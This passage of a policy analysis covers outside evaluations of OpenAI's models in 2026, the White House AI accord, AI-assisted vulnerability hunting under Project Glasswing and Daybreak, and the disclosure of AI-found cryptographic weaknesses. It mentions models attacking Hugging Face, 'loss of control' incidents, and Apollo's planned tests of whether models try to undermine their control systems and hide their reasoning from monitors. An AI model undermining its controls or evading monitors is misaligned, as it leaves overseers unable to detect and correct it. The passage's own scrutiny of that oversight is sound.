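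Charnock and colleagues wanted companies to start immediately with assessments that covered at least how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. They recommended continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly. Repeated visits, with extra ones after serious incidents, would be a stopgap. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether any redactions affected its conclusions.

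Evaluators also need somewhere to take serious concerns. The paper proposes making a senior employee responsible for responding to findings, with unresolved problems going to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. As assessments mature, evaluators would take the worst cases to a government agency if the company's governance had failed. That last step matters most in an emergency, but it helps only if the agency has the legal power and staff to act on the warning.

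Evaluators may come across a company's trade secrets by accident, and their work takes up engineers' time. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Most of these restrictions need not weaken an assessment, although supervision could discourage employees from speaking freely.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

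On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behavior that the company's own tests had missed. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce would review the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar problems. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

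The longest assessment with a stated length was Apollo's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. It would test four claims:

- Training did not reward such behavior.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
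- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each of these could turn out to be false, so readers will be able to tell whether OpenAI passed. The last two also directly concern what went wrong in July.

The table compares the GovAI recommendations with the July investigation and the two November agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | GovAI recommendation | Hugging Face investigation | Apollo | Transluce |
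|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Six days | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access to staff | Same as the company's own risk or senior alignment staff | Nine researchers, at the team's request | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Researchers who can provide context |
| What OpenAI may redact | Sensitive information only | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavorable | Trade secrets and other non-public information |
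| Public reports | At least four a year | One | Two | One, with no results on internal-only models |

Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team ignored a monitor's warning. If Apollo cannot see the relevant log and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it could keep a true account from the public.

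The restriction on internal-only models is worse. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will have access to at least one such model but cannot publish results about it. The main model in the July attack was also unreleased. If Transluce found another like it, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI but is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

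Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI approves its staff and covers its computing costs. It says its access is not "employee-like," and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can also explain its limits publicly, so readers will at least know how far to rely on the findings.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers thought it had not. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements but noted that none provided for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had given such checks as a main reason for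 embedding evaluators.

The harshest critics were three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Both are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their claims about access. The firings, whatever the reasons for them, may also make the remaining employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

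Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company had set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they could examine.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

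The agreements are useful, but they do not provide what Altman promised. Starting with a trial is reasonable, and four months inside the company is a big improvement on six days. But Altman did not make his promise conditional on an industry standard, and the evaluators had published minimum conditions two months earlier.

OpenAI also had a legal reason for caution. In the same week, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anything an assessor publishes could become evidence against OpenAI. The company therefore has a motive to control employees' statements, which is why outsiders should not leave that control to it.

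Goodfire fits the evaluators' conditions least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps a developer fix its training should not also certify the result.

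### Anthropic and the other developers

Amodei's promise went further than Altman's because it committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. But METR's three-week pilot was the only embedded assessment at Anthropic that Charnock and colleagues could report in September. They also noted general support for the idea from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, though neither had made a commitment like Amodei's. The evaluators' open letter cites a similar statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

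Comparing companies by their published terms is therefore a little unfair to OpenAI, because it opened itself to criticism by disclosing details of its agreements, and a company that has only expressed support has not.

### The White House accord

On September 29 the Trump administration offered a looser form of outside checking. Six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its four layers:

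1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems they should not reach.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

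The structure is sensible and similar to one banks use. If the people who run a control make a mistake, the internal team or the auditor can still catch it, and the board committee hears from both. But all four layers belong to the company or work for it. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time." President Trump called it self-policing. If an auditor found something alarming and the board committee ignored it, the accord would not require anyone to tell the government.

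On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It had 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3, CNA reports, and the White House announced these dates:

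| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company is doing anything, and they apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. But each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts work without a standard has to negotiate one with the client. The consultants who reviewed American foreclosures did this and ended up using different tests for different banks.

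### Could the industry regulate itself?

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could grow into an industry self-regulatory body that writes rules for its members and checks that they follow them, as FINRA does for American brokerage firms.

Like the proposed private verifiers, such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries. It could also choose and pay the auditors, so developers would not pick their own. But FINRA has compulsory membership and a public supervisor, and the accord provides neither. An AI company that disliked a rule could leave, and the largest developers could write standards that suited them and burdened smaller competitors.

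Antitrust risk is also greater without a public supervisor. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring note that even the planned meetings may raise concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. Congress would therefore have to do much of the work of creating a regulator to make self-regulation credible.

### Who counts as an independent assessor?

OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord. The accord does not define an independent assessment, so it leaves open whether the agreements are enough. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of their work. She would also be suspicious of a firm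 that assessed controls it had helped to design.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so a rule that favored accredited firms would bring it business. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, but her financial interest matters more when choosing a remedy, because firms like hers and non-profits like METR have different ideas of independence. An assurance firm normally takes a fee from the company it assesses and relies on professional standards to keep it honest. METR and Transluce refuse fees, but they have fewer established rules for how to do the work and no guarantee that a company will give them access again.

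An assurance firm knows how to check whether a company follows its procedures, while researchers at METR are better able to judge whether those procedures would stop a capable model. Desai accepts that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. A government could require a team with both and have someone other than the developer choose its members, as proposals for a common fund would do.

### A public evaluator

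Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids some of these problems because the government funds it. It has its own criteria for deciding when a model needs testing. For example, it may test a model that beats the previous best on general benchmarks, or retest one after the developer gives it new tools or someone else finds a way to improve its performance. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI set the period that the researchers could examine.

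AISI still depends on companies for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. A public evaluator that publishes harsh findings could lose access to the next model, as METR fears for itself, although a company would probably find it more awkward to refuse a government than a non-profit. AISI also answers to ministers, who may want good relations with AI companies for economic reasons.

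Inspectors in other dangerous industries have much stronger rights. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws that place government inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. A bank cannot choose its examiners or limit them to six weeks in one department. The evaluators due to start at OpenAI in December would be there at the company's invitation, and it could decide whether to invite them again.

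## 2026: AI companies as emergency cyber defenders

Outside evaluators needed OpenAI's permission to study its models. In 2026, governments and software makers came to depend on AI companies in a different way, because those companies owned the models that were best at finding software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI decided which defenders could use those models. Late in the year, the two companies also helped officials decide what the public would learn about weaknesses in encryption.

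### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was too good at attacking software. Project Glasswing would instead let selected organizations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access.

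Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. To search for flaws, Anthropic put the model on an isolated computer with a program's source code. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, examined them, and ran the program to check whether suspected flaws were real. Another copy of the model then threw out trivial reports. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD together cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash machines remotely. At that price, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of the same size.

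Mozilla said it had fixed 271 flaws that the model found in its Firefox browser. In May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked part of the company's own count by examining 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (91 percent) were real but only 1,094 (62 percent) were serious. The people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers, had by then repaired fewer than 100 of the roughly 500 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, a delay that free use of a model does little to fix.

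Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, denies that the latest models made a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers forecast that scores on a software engineering test would reach 87 percent a year later. Leading models scored around 80 percent, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for Mythos. But a rise from 80 to 93 percent cuts failures by almost two-thirds, and the test doesn't measure hacking. If the association is right that there was no sudden jump, governments had time to prepare.

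### Who was left out

All 11 launch partners were American. Axios reported that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still had no access to the model two weeks after the launch, although the National Security Agency (NSA) did. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and got the model before most of their competitors.

Being left out matters more for a hospital that runs old or custom programs than for users of widely shared software such as browsers, who benefit when they install the repaired version. Repairs can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack organizations that are slow to update.

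Anthropic limited access because every extra user increased the risk of misuse or theft. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorized people had already gained access to the model through a contractor's systems. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations, White House officials objected on security grounds, according to The Wall Street Journal. Officials evidently expected a say in choosing new partners, although they had not chosen the original ones.

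### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI gave access to more defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February. People who verified their identity and defensive purpose could use a model that refused fewer security requests. In April the company said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Daybreak, announced in May, combined this access with tools for finding and repairing flaws. Verified defenders got a more permissive model than ordinary users, and a smaller group doing authorized attack tests got the most permissive one.

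A lone engineer at a water utility had a better chance of getting help from OpenAI than from Glasswing. But checking someone's identity is little guide to what they will do. The two approaches became more alike in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

In late August, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that defenders had limited time to prepare for far more AI attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the letter followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models, and that OpenAI had just admitted it could have reacted sooner. The warning may well be correct, but AI companies create part of the danger and sell part of the defense, so officials need another source of advice on how much danger to expect and how much protection the defenses will provide.

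### What CISA could do

CISA should have been that source. Its budget was roughly $3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 30 times the value of the free use Anthropic promised, so a lack of money does not explain why it had no access to Mythos. Its staff had fallen from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400, and it had no Senate-confirmed director when Glasswing began. The administration's fiscal year 2027 budget request would cut another $707 million.

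CISA's emergency orders bind only civilian federal agencies. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described the orders as signals for everyone else. The agency can also subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure. A 2022 law will require infrastructure operators to report serious attacks within 72 hours once CISA issues a rule, which it had not done by April 2026. None of these powers lets CISA demand a private company's model or decide who else may use it.

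### The Pentagon tries to change a supplier's terms

The Pentagon had more power over AI companies than CISA did, and it had tried to use that power on Anthropic that winter. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for AI contracts that allowed any lawful use.

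On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic's model as essential to national security and the other treated the company as a danger to it.

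Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either banned use, which existing law and military policy already restricted. They objected to a company deciding which lawful missions its product could support, perhaps in the middle of one. SpaceX's limits on Starlink in Ukraine show why a military would worry about this. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had fallen behind the technology. For example, the government can legally buy data about Americans' movements and browsing, and AI could combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people.

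On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said included similar limits. In March Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The courts' first rulings differed. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. On April 8, the day after Anthropic announced Glasswing, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some serious harm, but gave more weight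 to the military's control over its suppliers during a war. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Neither ruling finally decided whether the designations were legal.

The Pentagon could reasonably have refused to renew the contract and bought from someone else. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Officials later wanted the company's help anyway. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly used Mythos that April.

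### November 25–30: Rumors and theoretical papers

The government depended even more on AI companies when it had to respond to discoveries that only they had made in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. According to a timeline by thezvi, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding back major discoveries in the field.

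On November 29 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, said he knew about an Anthropic paper and posted a cryptographic hash of its title. Nobody can recover a title directly from its hash, but anyone can hash guesses until one matches, and the title was public by the next morning.

Anthropic released four theoretical papers that evening. Some of the results concerned two "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to protect data from both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. Anthropic said the results had no practical effect on today's security, though they somewhat lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards. The company had shown drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. More than 20 of the cryptographers, who had organized that weekend as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published their own assessment. They agreed that the work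 was far from a practical attack and recommended continuing the move to the new standards. One member, Daniele Micciancio, noted that stopping would leave companies on older methods that are easier to break, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

### December 2: Two official statements

Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. In its press release, NSA (2026) said companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use and described "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

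The two descriptions are compatible, because an enemy can copy encrypted data now and read it years later. A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca gives the condition for trouble:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing their encryption takes four, and someone will be able to break the current encryption in eight. Records sent just before the replacement is complete should stay secret until year 14, but anyone who copied them could read them from year 8. Records sent during the past two years are also at risk, and no upgrade can protect copies already made. The threat can be significant even though nobody can break the encryption today.

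The agencies could have explained this more clearly, and they did not say which encryption was affected or whether the discoveries were the ones Anthropic had just published. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that a US official said the discoveries were different from Anthropic's but would not name the companies. Even specialists could easily confuse the two sets of discoveries. For example, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advisory to Anthropic's papers.

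The official response was also part of an existing policy. Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the transition, and the federal deadline had moved from 2035 to 2030. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies made their assessment with the companies involved, but set no specific timetable for private firms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to work faster, but told most users to take a measured approach.

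### December 2–5: The companies speak

Late on December 2, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's call to change encryption standards. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he could not yet give all the details.

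On December 3 Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from one widely used form of encryption. Elon Musk issued a warning early that morning, then wrote on December 4 that there was no immediate risk. The same day a false rumor of a mathematical breakthrough spread widely enough that OpenAI's Mark Chen denied it. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

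OpenAI and Anthropic explained their part in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current encryption while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's theoretical papers. Both companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

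### Who decided, and who could check?

The companies and the government apparently decided together what to tell the public. The published statements do not say who made the final decision, or whether either side could have released more without the other's agreement. They also don't mention any legal duty to report the findings, so another company with similar findings might have been free not to report them.

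Outside cryptographers could check the theoretical papers because Anthropic published the proofs, but they had nothing comparable for the undisclosed findings. The NSA was probably the best public body to check those, since its main work is making and breaking codes, but it did not publish its analysis. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, which makes the basic claim more believable, although they did not say whether they had found the same ones. The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

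A better arrangement would let a few cryptographers with no stake in the companies examine the findings in confidence and publish a judgment of how urgent the findings are. The review group had just done something similar for Anthropic's papers.

### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, according to a photo caption in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). A dangerous discovery is publicity for a model's abilities, but it also makes regulation more likely. Because the companies withheld the dates of the discoveries, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic knew about the weaknesses before the sale.

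Security vendors had a simpler interest, which was sales. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing encryption, told Otto that the alert was another reason to start upgrading now. Independent cryptographers gave the same advice, so his interest is no reason to ignore it, but a vendor's estimate of how much a customer needs to buy deserves more suspicion. Joseph Hall, who works for another encryption company, said something unlikely to help sales when he told the Journal that the government was not saying the sky was falling.

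The NSA both protects American secrets and collects foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that others don't know about. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that it had planted a back door in an encryption standard. The government later withdrew the standard. In this case, the NSA urged everyone to stop using the weak encryption, which would reduce its ability to exploit the flaw. This is good evidence that the agency took the danger seriously, but doesn't show how long it waited before warning people.

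### The argument over secrecy

Companies usually keep a software flaw secret for a few weeks or months while someone repairs it, then publish the details. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so publishing the method early could help attackers long before most users were safe. OpenAI and Anthropic also defended looking for weaknesses, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

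Critics objected to how the companies handled the news. The mathematician Elliot Glazer wrote that Anthropic and others who had kept its theoretical paper secret for weeks had caused "unnecessary panic". Thezvi replied that the critics had wrongly assumed nothing else was behind the rumors. The theoretical paper posed no immediate danger, and keeping it secret encouraged people to imagine something worse. But the undisclosed findings were real, and a method that could help attackers was worth hiding.

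The companies could have said on November 30 that they had found other weaknesses and reported them to the government, without revealing the method. They said this only five days later, after the NSA's warning had already led people to guess. The companies said they had consulted the government on timing, so its wishes may explain the delay, but the delay left the public confused.

Secrecy also works only if the companies can keep the secret. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels in a framework from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Security at that level may stop criminals but probably not a determined foreign government. The article also reports that US officials had revealed software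 that can break some encryption, a claim that goes further than the agencies' published statements.

Better protection would mean cutting some systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive work, which would slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said AI companies should "be required to do a lot more". Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defenses were insufficient against the most sophisticated state-backed hackers, and said no leading AI developer had reached the level of security required.
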